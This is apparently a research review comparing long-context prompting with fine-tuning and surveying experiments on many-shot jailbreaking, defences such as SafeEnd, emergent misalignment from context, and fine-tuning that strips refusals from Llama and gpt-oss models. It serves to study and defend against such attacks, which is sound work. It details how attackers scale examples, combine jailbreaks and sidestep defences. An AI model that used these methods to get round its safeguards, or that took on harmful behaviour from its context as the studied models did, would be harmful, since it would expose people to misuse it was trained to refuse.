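The result supports the earlier point about API customers supplying documents that a developer filtered out of the training data. If the documents fit in the context, the model may reason from them more flexibly than it would after simple training on them.

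### Learning a new pattern from equal data

Studies that compare the two methods on new skills have disagreed, partly because they set up fine-tuning differently. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He et al., 2024) tested seven small models on problems with a hidden shortcut, such as a long sum in which one group of terms is always multiplied by zero. On three of the four tasks, every model did better with up to 32 examples in the prompt than after full fine-tuning on 1,600 examples. On one task about relations between entities, Yi-6B scored 98% with examples in the prompt and 52.5% after fine-tuning. On the fourth task, arithmetic, fine-tuning worked better for four of the seven models.

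However, Yin and colleagues trained with only one pass over the data. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) list this among the flaws that have made earlier comparisons inconclusive. In their experiments, they allowed up to 50 passes and used whichever number worked best. The median best number was 7.5 for the Llama 2 models and 37 for the Llama 3 models, which suggests one pass can leave a model badly undertrained.

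Ghosh and colleagues used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow precise artificial rules. One such rule replaces a symbol with either "3 1" or "1 2 3", with equal probability, and applying rules like this repeatedly produces a full string. No model could have seen these languages in pre-training, and a program can check whether any string is valid. They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, giving each model the same strings, up to 1,024, either in its prompt or as training data.

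To score the result, they compared valid strings with invalid ones that differed by a single edit. A model that has learned the language should assign higher probability to the valid strings. The score, AUC, is the chance that the model assigns a randomly chosen valid string a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99 with enough examples, such as 512. In-context learning was much less consistent. With up to 32 examples, the most that fitted into every model's context, the average ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Llama 2 7B did better than Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral 7B did better than its 12-billion-weight successor. In-context learning did worst when the language used tokens that the model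 had rarely seen in pre-training, even though the rules were the same.

On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning for most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. In-context learning came close in three of the models with about seven billion weights. Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the language to see how well the learning carried over. The two methods scored about equally, and both did well only when the language had changed least. Fine-tuning carried over better in a test on ordinary English, but Ghosh and colleagues consider that test less reliable because the models may have seen the data before.

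They also checked whether the same strings were easy or hard for both methods. The correlation was positive but tended to fall as the models learned more. A prompted model and a fine-tuned copy can therefore reach similar scores while behaving differently on individual cases, which is a reason not to take "approximates fine-tuning" too literally.

This is the best controlled of these comparisons, but it probably overstates the advantage of fine-tuning for removing refusals, because a formal language is new to the model, whereas a chatbot has already learned how to answer questions. The models also had no instruction training. The variation between models is probably more relevant to the security gap. Fine-tuning worked on all 18, but how well a long prompt worked was hard to predict from a model's size or age.

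### Prompts that improve through trial and error

Examples are only one way to use a context. A customer can also write better instructions, and software can now automate this. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a system that starts from a simple prompt and repeats the following steps:

1. It runs the prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its answers and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
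2. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions.
3. If the new prompt scores better on those tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set.
4. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one task in the larger set.

The last step keeps the search from getting stuck on one good idea. On four tasks, always revising the prompt with the best overall score gave about half as much improvement. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loop is roughly analogous to training, with the written diagnosis acting as the gradient because it indicates which way to change the prompt. Unlike a gradient, the diagnosis can be vague or wrong.

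Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. GRPO used 24,000 scored attempts (rollouts) per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B, an open model.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
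|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

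GEPA scored higher than GRPO on every task except AIME. Its biggest gains were on tasks where a good strategy is easy to put into words. For HotpotQA, the final prompt included an instruction to use the second search to find documents the first had missed, not to rephrase the question. The GRPO runs used LoRA, but a check with full fine-tuning gave a similar result.

These prompts are ordinary text, so an API customer can use them. On GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2. Unchanged prompts that GEPA had developed entirely on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points.

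The comparison is better evidence of how quickly each method improves than of the best performance it can reach. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, but some other change to the weights would very likely do better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this distinction between how efficiently a method searches and the range of behaviour it can express. It also notes that GEPA gets richer feedback, since GRPO learns only from scores.

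A later study by some of the same researchers is less favourable to prompting alone. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) write that optimising the context typically can't match the gains from updating the weights. They ran reinforcement learning for longer, until it levelled off or reached 1,500 steps, and compared it with GEPA alone and with a method that alternates between the two. The alternating method did best on all three main tasks. On a hard version of HoVer, its fitted curve levelled off at 25.0%, compared with 17.3% for reinforcement learning alone.

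They also found that after reinforcement learning on maths, Qwen3 8B had almost completely lost its capacity to learn the HoVer task through further training. Prompting avoids this disadvantage because it doesn't change the weights.

Prompt search can also fail outright. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make Qwen3 8B endorse users' actions about as often as people do. After about 8,000 scored attempts, GEPA had found no instruction that improved on the original. This case is closer to refusals than maths is, because the aim was to shift a trained tendency rather than teach a strategy. A suitable prompt may still exist, but an attacker who relied on the same search would not have found it.

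### Learned prefixes and the limits of text

When a transformer reads text, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value carries the information they receive. Examples in a prompt affect the model only through these vectors. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights frozen and trains a set of keys and values directly at every layer. It applies prefix tuning, a stronger form of soft prompting, to reasoning.

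On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41.9% with the learned prefix, higher than with either LoRA or full fine-tuning on the same data. On school maths problems, Llama 2 scored 44.8 points higher with a learned prefix than with the best set of text examples, and needed 90% less computation to answer. Adding more text examples made the results worse. No method raised the score on competition maths. The unmodified model scored about 13%, the prefix didn't change that, and fine-tuning lowered it to about 10%.

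Gupta and colleagues explain the prefix's advantage over LoRA by counting the new directions that each method can add to the values in one attention layer. A prefix of $m$ vectors can add up to $m$. LoRA modifies the values of tokens already in the context, so it can add at most

$$\min(t, r)$$

where $t$ is the number of independent directions in the context's token vectors and $r$ is the rank of the correction. A prefix of 64 vectors could therefore add up to 64 directions, and a rank-16 correction no more than 16. (Neither can exceed the number of directions that the layer has left unused.) Text examples are more constrained than a learned prefix, because their keys and values must come from real tokens that have passed through the frozen weights.

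So a model with frozen weights can learn a good deal more than it does from a text prompt. Customers can't use trained prefixes or soft prompts through an API that accepts only text. Gupta and colleagues note that current software for running models doesn't natively support trained prefixes. If a provider offered to train them, the service would amount to another fine-tuning API, and the provider would still need to check the data and the result.

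### The missing comparison on frontier models

No 2026 study appears to compare long-context learning with fine-tuning on the same current frontier model. The closest experiments each test only one of the two.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) compares GPT-5 with much smaller models fine-tuned on thousands of labelled pairs of research ideas. Adding three examples to the prompt did not help GPT-5. At its highest reasoning setting, its accuracy went from 61.1% to 60.4%, and the fine-tuned models remained more accurate. But three examples are a poor test of what thousands in the prompt could do, and prompting and fine-tuning were tested on different models.

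*EdgeBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model, on 42 long tasks with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the longer window after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The longer window helped even though the model could also keep notes in files in both cases. The experiment varied only the window size and included no fine-tuned model for comparison.

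It is unclear whether the gap has widened or narrowed as models have improved. Agrawal and colleagues credit part of GEPA's success to recent progress in following instructions, and Vassilyev and colleagues argue that a context can now hold real strategies, whereas early prompt optimisation mostly searched for wording that happened to work. Both points suggest that prompting has improved relative to fine-tuning. But the formal-language results give little reason to expect in-context learning to improve steadily from one model to the next. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which will make it harder for outside researchers to run the comparison on closed models.

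### Which gains a context can reproduce

Context can match, and sometimes exceed, the gains from training when those gains come from telling a model what to do, such as which labels to use, what format to follow, or which strategy to try. It also works well for supplying facts, as long as they fit in the window and the model can keep them apart. Training does better when a model must learn a pattern that pre-training didn't cover, or when there is much more useful data than the window can hold. These results agree fairly well with the theoretical limits on what a prompt can select.

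Removing refusals looks more like the first kind of gain, since the model already has the ability. But this is an inference from harmless tasks, and it may not hold because developers specifically train models to resist having their refusals removed, whereas nobody trains them to resist learning to handle banking questions.

In-context learning can narrow the gap in ability between API access and weight access, but it can't reverse that gap, even when it beats fine-tuning. People with the weights can put the same text into their own copy of the model or, as Tiwari and colleagues did, combine in-context learning with fine-tuning.

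### When each cost falls

Ghosh and colleagues gave fine-tuning and in-context learning equal data but didn't try to equalise compute, because fine-tuning uses a lot of compute once, during training, while in-context learning does so every time the model answers.

The banking examples in Bertsch and colleagues' study averaged about 27 tokens, so 1,000 of them total about 27,000. Ten training passes over that set process 270,000 tokens, after which the model no longer needs to process the examples. If the examples are in the prompt instead, the model processes them with every question, which adds up to 270,000 tokens after ten questions and 270 million after 10,000. Training takes more computation per token than processing a prompt, but only by a small factor.

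Two methods reduce the repeated computation. A provider can store the processed examples so that the model doesn't have to process them again each time. Every new token must still attend to all of them, however, so Bertsch and colleagues suggest that training on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 even if the accuracy is similar. Using a shorter prompt also reduces the computation. GEPA's instructions were up to 9.2 times shorter than the prompts of a leading competing method that also inserts examples. Finding an optimised prompt took thousands of attempts, but reusing it takes little compute.

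Fine-tuning loses its cost advantage when each task comes up only a few times. Bertsch and colleagues point out that running several specialised models can cost more than running one general model with different prompts. A long context is therefore the better choice for a handful of answers, but someone who wants thousands of the same kind has good reason to fine-tune a model.

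## Experiments on overriding safeguards through long contexts

If prompts are good at selecting among a model's existing abilities, a prompt full of examples of compliance should be able to undo refusal training. Researchers have tested this since 2024 with many-shot jailbreaking, which puts hundreds of invented exchanges in the prompt. The attack worked very well on 2023 models. Results on later models vary widely, and researchers disagree about why the attack works and whether training can stop it.

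### The original experiments on 2023 models

Anil and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0 and also attacked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt contained examples written by a helpful-only model, followed by a new request. The researchers tried to elicit three kinds of behaviour: help with misuse such as weapons or disinformation, yes-or-no answers that express a malign personality, and insults in reply to harmless questions.

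The attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful answers to misuse requests was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the behaviour on the personality questions. Part of the team also repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. Many-shot prompts succeeded against Claude 2.0 more often than any other technique in the benchmark.

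Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples than smaller ones, because they learned faster from context. Performance on harmless tasks improved with more examples in much the same way. Anil and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to block without making the model less useful.

### A power law for harmful answers

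Counting harmful answers reveals little when an attack almost never succeeds. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, and took the negative logarithm. A value of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 1%, and 0.7 to about 50%, so lower values are better for the attacker. The average value fell with the number of examples, $n$, according to a power law:

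$$-\log P = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$C$ sets how high the curve starts, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is a floor that the curve can't go below, however many examples are added.

To see why the difference between $C$ and $\alpha$ matters, suppose that $K$ is 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and an attack succeeds once the value has fallen to 1. The number of examples the attacker needs is then

$$n = C^{1/\alpha} = C^{2}$$

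If $C$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the attacker needs 100 examples. If safety training doubles $C$ to 20, the attacker needs 400. If training instead leaves $C$ at 10 and halves $\alpha$ to 0.25, the attacker needs 10,000. If training reduces $\alpha$ to zero, adding examples never helps.

Anil and colleagues tracked these numbers while models went through supervised fine-tuning (training on model answers) and reinforcement learning. Both raised $C$ but barely changed $\alpha$ or $K$, so the attack needed more examples but still worked. They got the same result when they trained models to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples.

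A delay can still be useful because context windows are finite. If each example takes 250 tokens, the 400 examples in the illustration above would take 100,000 tokens, which many models accept. Doubling $C$ twice more would require 6,400 examples, or 1.6 million tokens, too many for a one-million-token window. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher $C$ might be enough for a model with a limited window. However, they also found that adding a second, unrelated jailbreak raised the success rate at every length they tested. If another technique halves $C$, the attacker needs a quarter as many examples.

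Forecasts of this kind assume that the power law is the right formula, which is uncertain. Arora and colleagues compared it with their Bayesian formula and two others on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. Their tests included a new many-shot jailbreaking dataset and left out the last 10% of each context window, because many models performed worse there. Most differences in fit were not statistically significant, but the formulas have different implications for defence. Under the power law, a higher $C$ multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, whereas under the Bayesian formula, as in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, making the harmful behaviour less likely at the start only adds a fixed number of examples.

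### Whether targeted training can stop the attack

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about training. (Panickssery also worked on the original study.) They reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B and retrained the model on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks ending in a refusal. This both raised and flattened the curve. On a dataset of insults, the fitted slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so more examples no longer helped the attacker. With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model was highly susceptible, while the attack almost never worked on the retrained one. The retrained model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

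The two studies' results may differ because of the attack lengths they used. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of 8 to 65 examples and tested with no more than 48, so their tests stayed within the range used in training. Targeted training may work well up to the lengths it covers and less well beyond them. If so, a developer could train on longer attacks, although this would cost more.

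On one of the four datasets, the slope stayed negative after retraining. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would begin to work again on that dataset at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of that length. But in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, which would easily fit an attack of the projected length.

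Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a defence that doesn't change the model's weights. The company hosting a model can remove any markers in a customer's text that make part of it look like an earlier reply from the model, so the attacker has to use imitation markers. On three of the four datasets, this stopped the attack at the longest lengths tested. It would help less on an API that lets customers write the model's earlier replies, because the attacker could supply fake replies directly.

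### Willingness or knowledge

The original experiments suggest that the examples mainly make a model willing to answer and add little to what it knows. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it examples from other categories of misuse. The attack failed when all the examples concerned discrimination, but when they came from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as it did with examples of deception. They found the same pattern in most of the other categories they tested.

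This matters for attackers who lack expertise. Someone who doesn't know how to make a biological weapon can't write the hundreds of correct answers that the standard attack requires. They could instead use varied examples from easier subjects, but the technical content of the answer then has to come from the model's weights. The attacker also needs a source of examples. Anil and colleagues note that an open helpful-only model could write them, so an attacker could use a weaker open model to override the safeguards of a stronger closed one.

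The probability measure is less informative here. When the examples and the test answer come from the same dataset, the model can give the answer a higher probability partly because it has learned the dataset's style and typical length. Some of the fall in the power-law curve may therefore have little to do with refusals.

Kim and colleagues offer stronger evidence that a long context can weaken a model's safeguards without teaching it anything harmful. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with contexts containing different kinds of material. Attack success depended mainly on context length. At a given length, using 128, 512 or 2,048 examples made little difference, except to the point at which success began to fall. On Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless text weakened refusals.

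Kim and colleagues also found that, with the instruction used in most of their experiments, success peaked at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the 128,000-token limit. A power law doesn't predict this pattern. Contrary to the original study, examples on varied topics had no consistent advantage over examples on a single topic. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference, since theirs came from public datasets and the earlier ones from a model without safety training. If the attack works best with harmful material that the target model has never seen, it would be harder to carry out on a large scale.

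However, most of these experiments began with an instruction that encouraged misbehaviour. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context neared its maximum length. So the results show that length weakens refusals, especially when combined with another attack, but not that filler text alone reliably overrides a model's safeguards.

The results with harmless text don't fit well with the idea that a long prompt imitates fine-tuning, because harmless or meaningless text contains no lesson about complying with dangerous requests. A simpler explanation is that refusal training works less well in very long contexts, perhaps because developers do most of it on short ones. An API user would benefit from the override either way, but the explanation matters for defence, because a developer who trains a model to resist only harmful examples could leave it vulnerable to other long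 prompts. Kim and colleagues saw a sign of this in Llama 3.1 8B, whose instruction-tuned version was less vulnerable than the base model to contexts of harmful examples but more vulnerable to contexts of harmless ones.

Overriding a refusal could also make the answer worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested this with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and found that the jailbroken models kept their capabilities. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the text with ciphers, so the finding may not apply to prompts with hundreds of examples.

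The many-shot experiments did not test whether an attacker could also supply missing knowledge by adding documents to the context.

### Drift inside the model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, examined the effect of the examples inside the network. They recorded the vector a model uses to represent the end of a harmful request, first without examples and then with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples before the request. To compare the vectors, they projected them onto a two-dimensional map built from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, which fell in different regions.

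In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the request started in the harmful region, where the models refuse. Each increase in the number of examples moved it further towards the harmless region, and by 16 examples it was entirely on that side. The models seemed to represent the request as more innocent, although its wording had not changed.

Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as implicit malicious fine-tuning. They use a theorem by Dherin and colleagues, which treats a context as a temporary weight update, to argue that the update from harmful examples in a context resembles the update from training on them. In places, they call the prompted model and the fine-tuned model equivalent.

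The argument for equivalence is weaker than the evidence for drift. It uses a first-order approximation, which treats a small change in the weights as having a proportional effect on the model's representation of the request, $Z$:

$$\Delta Z \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla Z\,\nabla L_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The gradient $\nabla L_i$ gives the direction in which training on example $i$ would move the weights, and $\nabla Z$ describes how the representation changes when the weights move. The derivation assumes that the context acts as a step of training on the examples, and calculates how that step would change the representation. It doesn't show that a real model's context acts this way, and neither does the theorem by Dherin and colleagues.

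The formula also does not easily account for the drift. It divides by $N$, so it gives the average effect of the examples, not their total effect. If 16 similar examples push in roughly the same direction, their average effect is about the same as that of one. The formula predicts a growing drift only if $\eta$ grows with the number of examples, and the argument includes no reason to expect that. A first-order approximation is also least reliable when the change is large, as it presumably is when a model goes from refusing to complying.

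Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation leaves out details of the architecture and of each model's safety training. The drift measurements cover only prompting, with at most 16 examples, in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They are good evidence that examples change how small models represent a harmful request, but weak evidence that the change matches fine-tuning. A more direct test would fine-tune a copy of each model on the same examples and check whether its representations moved in the same direction by a similar amount.

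### One refusal placed after the request

Chen and colleagues reasoned from the same theory that if harmful examples act like harmful training, a good example should act like corrective training. Their simple defence, SafeEnd, follows the customer's request with one fixed exchange in which an assistant refuses to help with something harmful. It requires no retraining or access to the weights.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, as judged by an automated safety classifier. The many-shot prompts contained 32 examples. Crescendo is a different attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates over a conversation.

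| Model | Many-shot, no defence | Many-shot, SafeEnd | Crescendo, no defence | Crescendo, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 48.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o (API) | 10.2 | 4.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (API) | 10.5 | 4.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 |

The defence also worked against longer attacks. Attacks with up to 256 examples succeeded at most about 4% of the time on each of the four models in that test, which included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The defence had little effect on usefulness. Llama's average score on seven ordinary benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to each answer.

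The undefended figures are less certain than they look in the table. In the main results, the attack's success rate on Qwen is 39.5% with 32 examples. In the test of longer attacks, it is 22.0% with 32 examples and reaches 39.5% only with 256. This discrepancy doesn't affect the large difference that SafeEnd made, but it makes the figures a poor guide to how quickly the success rate rises as examples are added.

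The many-shot success rate depended heavily on where the refusal was placed. On Llama, it was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the context, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% at the end. A theory in which each example adds its own small update doesn't predict this, because a sum is the same in any order. These models also process text from left to right, so text placed after a request can't change how the model represented the request. The refusal probably works because it is the last thing the model processes before answering.

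Anil and colleagues had found something similar on Claude 2.0. Putting examples of refusals before a 205-example attack reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while putting written warnings before and after the attack reduced it to 2%. In both studies, the defences that worked well added text after the attacker's material.

A determined attacker would probably do better against SafeEnd than these tests suggest, since none of the attacks was designed with the defence in mind. Chen and colleagues list tests against adaptive attackers as future work. The defence also depends on who controls the end of the prompt. An API provider can add a refusal to every request on its own servers, but people running a model from its weights can leave it out. So a simple defence like this helps preserve the security gap, even if the underlying weakness is the same in both settings.

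### Results on newer models

Many-shot attacks succeeded much less often on undefended API models than on the small open ones. The success rate was about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. Even with 256 examples, the attack succeeded only 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Larger models may still learn faster from examples, as Anil and colleagues found within the Claude 2.0 family, but differences in safety training now seem to matter more. The comparison with 2024 is only rough because the studies used different requests and judges.

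Despite their low many-shot rates, these models were vulnerable to another jailbreak. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, Crescendo succeeded every time against GPT-4o and 88.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For an attacker using an API, a conversation of ordinary length was therefore more effective than a long list of examples.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) provides the most recent evidence on frontier models. It examines emergent misalignment, in which bad examples on one narrow subject make a model behave badly on unrelated ones. For instance, after reading reckless financial advice, a model might tell a lonely person to cut off all their friends. Emergent misalignment is a broader change than complying with a harmful request, so the paper offers only indirect evidence about refusals.

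When given eight examples of bad financial advice presented as an assistant's replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to the test questions 30.6% of the time, and Grok 4.1 did so 10.9% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but their test had only 32 answers per condition, so the true rate could be as high as roughly 10%.

In Gemini, the misalignment rate fell from 40.6% with two examples to 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this comparison, so the decline could come from the particular examples they added. Still, it is the opposite of the trend in the original study. In a separate test with up to 128 examples, most open models refused or became incoherent instead of following the bad advice.

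The way the examples appeared in the prompt mattered more than how many there were. When Gemini received the same bad financial advice as documents to consult, only 0.6% of its answers were misaligned. Its behaviour seems to have depended on whether the text looked like behaviour it should continue. This is another problem for explanations based on implicit weight changes, because Dherin and colleagues' theorem gives a weight update for both versions of the prompt. The existence of an update therefore can't explain why only one version changed the model's behaviour.

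Gemini also gave bad advice on the same subjects as its examples. Liu and colleagues gave it a mixture of harmful and safe documents on finance or sports, and varied only whether the prompt presented them as evidence or as behaviour to follow. Gemini gave unsafe answers 1.0% of the time for finance and 2.6% for sports when the documents were presented as evidence, compared with 18.8% and 54.5% when they were presented as behaviour to follow. Some frontier models therefore still pick up harmful behaviour from their context, though reckless advice about investments or extreme sports requires far less expertise than the misuse that most concerns governments.

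No published study appears to have tested a 2026 frontier model with many-shot prompts of several hundred thousand tokens and scored the answers for useful harmful content. The available results make it unlikely that adding examples alone works as reliably as it did on Claude 2.0, but they don't rule out a weakness at lengths with no reported tests.

Liu and colleagues also stopped the broad misalignment in Gemini with a system message that labelled the supplied text as untrusted evidence. Two kinds of attack produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time without the message, and none in 105 answers per condition with it. Such a message could protect a business whose software reads text from strangers, but it does much less against an attacker with their own API account, who can usually write the system message or leave it out.

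## Experiments on removing safeguards by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments provide a baseline for judging how much a long context can achieve, because they test what people can do with a model's weights. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much data and money it takes to remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning, and how well the model works afterwards. They have also tested whether fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities and whether developers can prevent either change. A prompt that overcame a model's refusals would match only part of what an attacker with the weights can do.

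### Small datasets and falling costs

Two studies from October 2023 showed that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and a small Llama 2 model from its weights. Training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction. By comparison, developers use thousands or millions of examples in safety training. Training on ordinary harmless datasets also weakened both models' refusals, though less, so a business could damage a model's safeguards by accident.

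Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used fine-tuning to remove refusals from what was then the most capable open-weight model. The original refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned version refused 0.6%. The model's score on a broad knowledge test went from 62% to 63%, so by that measure it lost no capability. The work used one graphics processor (GPU) and cost less than $200, including generating the training data.

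*Badllama 3* (2024) reports that by July 2024, the computing cost of removing safeguards from the larger Llama 3 70B had fallen below $2.50, and the training took 45 minutes. The changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model.

### How the safety gap grows with model size

Refusal rates show whether a model will answer, but not whether the answer is any use. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two questions in one measure of usable dangerous ability:

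$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

In the biology tests, accuracy is the share of correct answers on multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Compliance is the share of 283 openly harmful requests that the model answers. The two measures use separate questions because a public test with expert answers to dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. The safety gap is the difference in accuracy multiplied by compliance between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Someone with the weights can close the whole safety gap, so the argument that long-context learning erodes the security gap depends on how much of the safety gap a prompt can close.

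Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the test requests, while the fine-tuned models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest.

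Suppose both of those models comply with 95% of requests after fine-tuning. The small one then has an effective dangerous capability of 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.52, and the large one has 0.81. With safeguards in place, both score below 0.05, so they look about equally safe. The gap between the scores with safeguards and after fine-tuning therefore grows with model size, because the larger model has more knowledge. Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

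The formula probably understates this growth. Each question has four options, so a model that complied with every request but guessed every answer would still score about 0.25. With the usual correction for guessing, 55% accuracy implies knowledge of about 40% of the answers, and 85% implies about 80%. By that estimate, knowledge doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while the score rises by only a little more than half.

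The measure could also be too high for other reasons. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that models may be worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones used to measure accuracy. Fine-tuning also lowered ratings of the models' answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, and this damage did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. But another method, which edits the weights without training, removed refusals and left the quality of these answers almost unchanged. An attacker with the weights can try both methods and keep the better result.

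### Adding ability as well as removing refusals

Removing a model's safeguards makes it more useful to an attacker without teaching it anything new. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how much more an attacker could gain by also training it for dangerous tasks (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

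The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They then trained for ability in two areas:

- For biology, the model learned to use a web browser while working on specialist questions, including some written to improve its weakest skill, finding errors in laboratory procedures.
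- For cybersecurity, it practised with a command-line terminal and a browser on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

The biology scores rose substantially. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Even after the extra training, it was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

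The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Neither the gpt-oss models nor OpenAI's closed model o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

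Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with o3. In biology, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge that rarely appears in textbooks, and lower on OpenAI's other tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss.

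Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. This fits the earlier evidence that eliciting an ability is easier than teaching a new one. It also supports the argument that long-context learning erodes the security gap, because a prompt might remove refusals as fine-tuning did, and many API customers can already give a model a browser.

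But the study may understate how much a patient attacker with better data could gain from training. gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The specialist datasets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and the researchers didn't try further pre-training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

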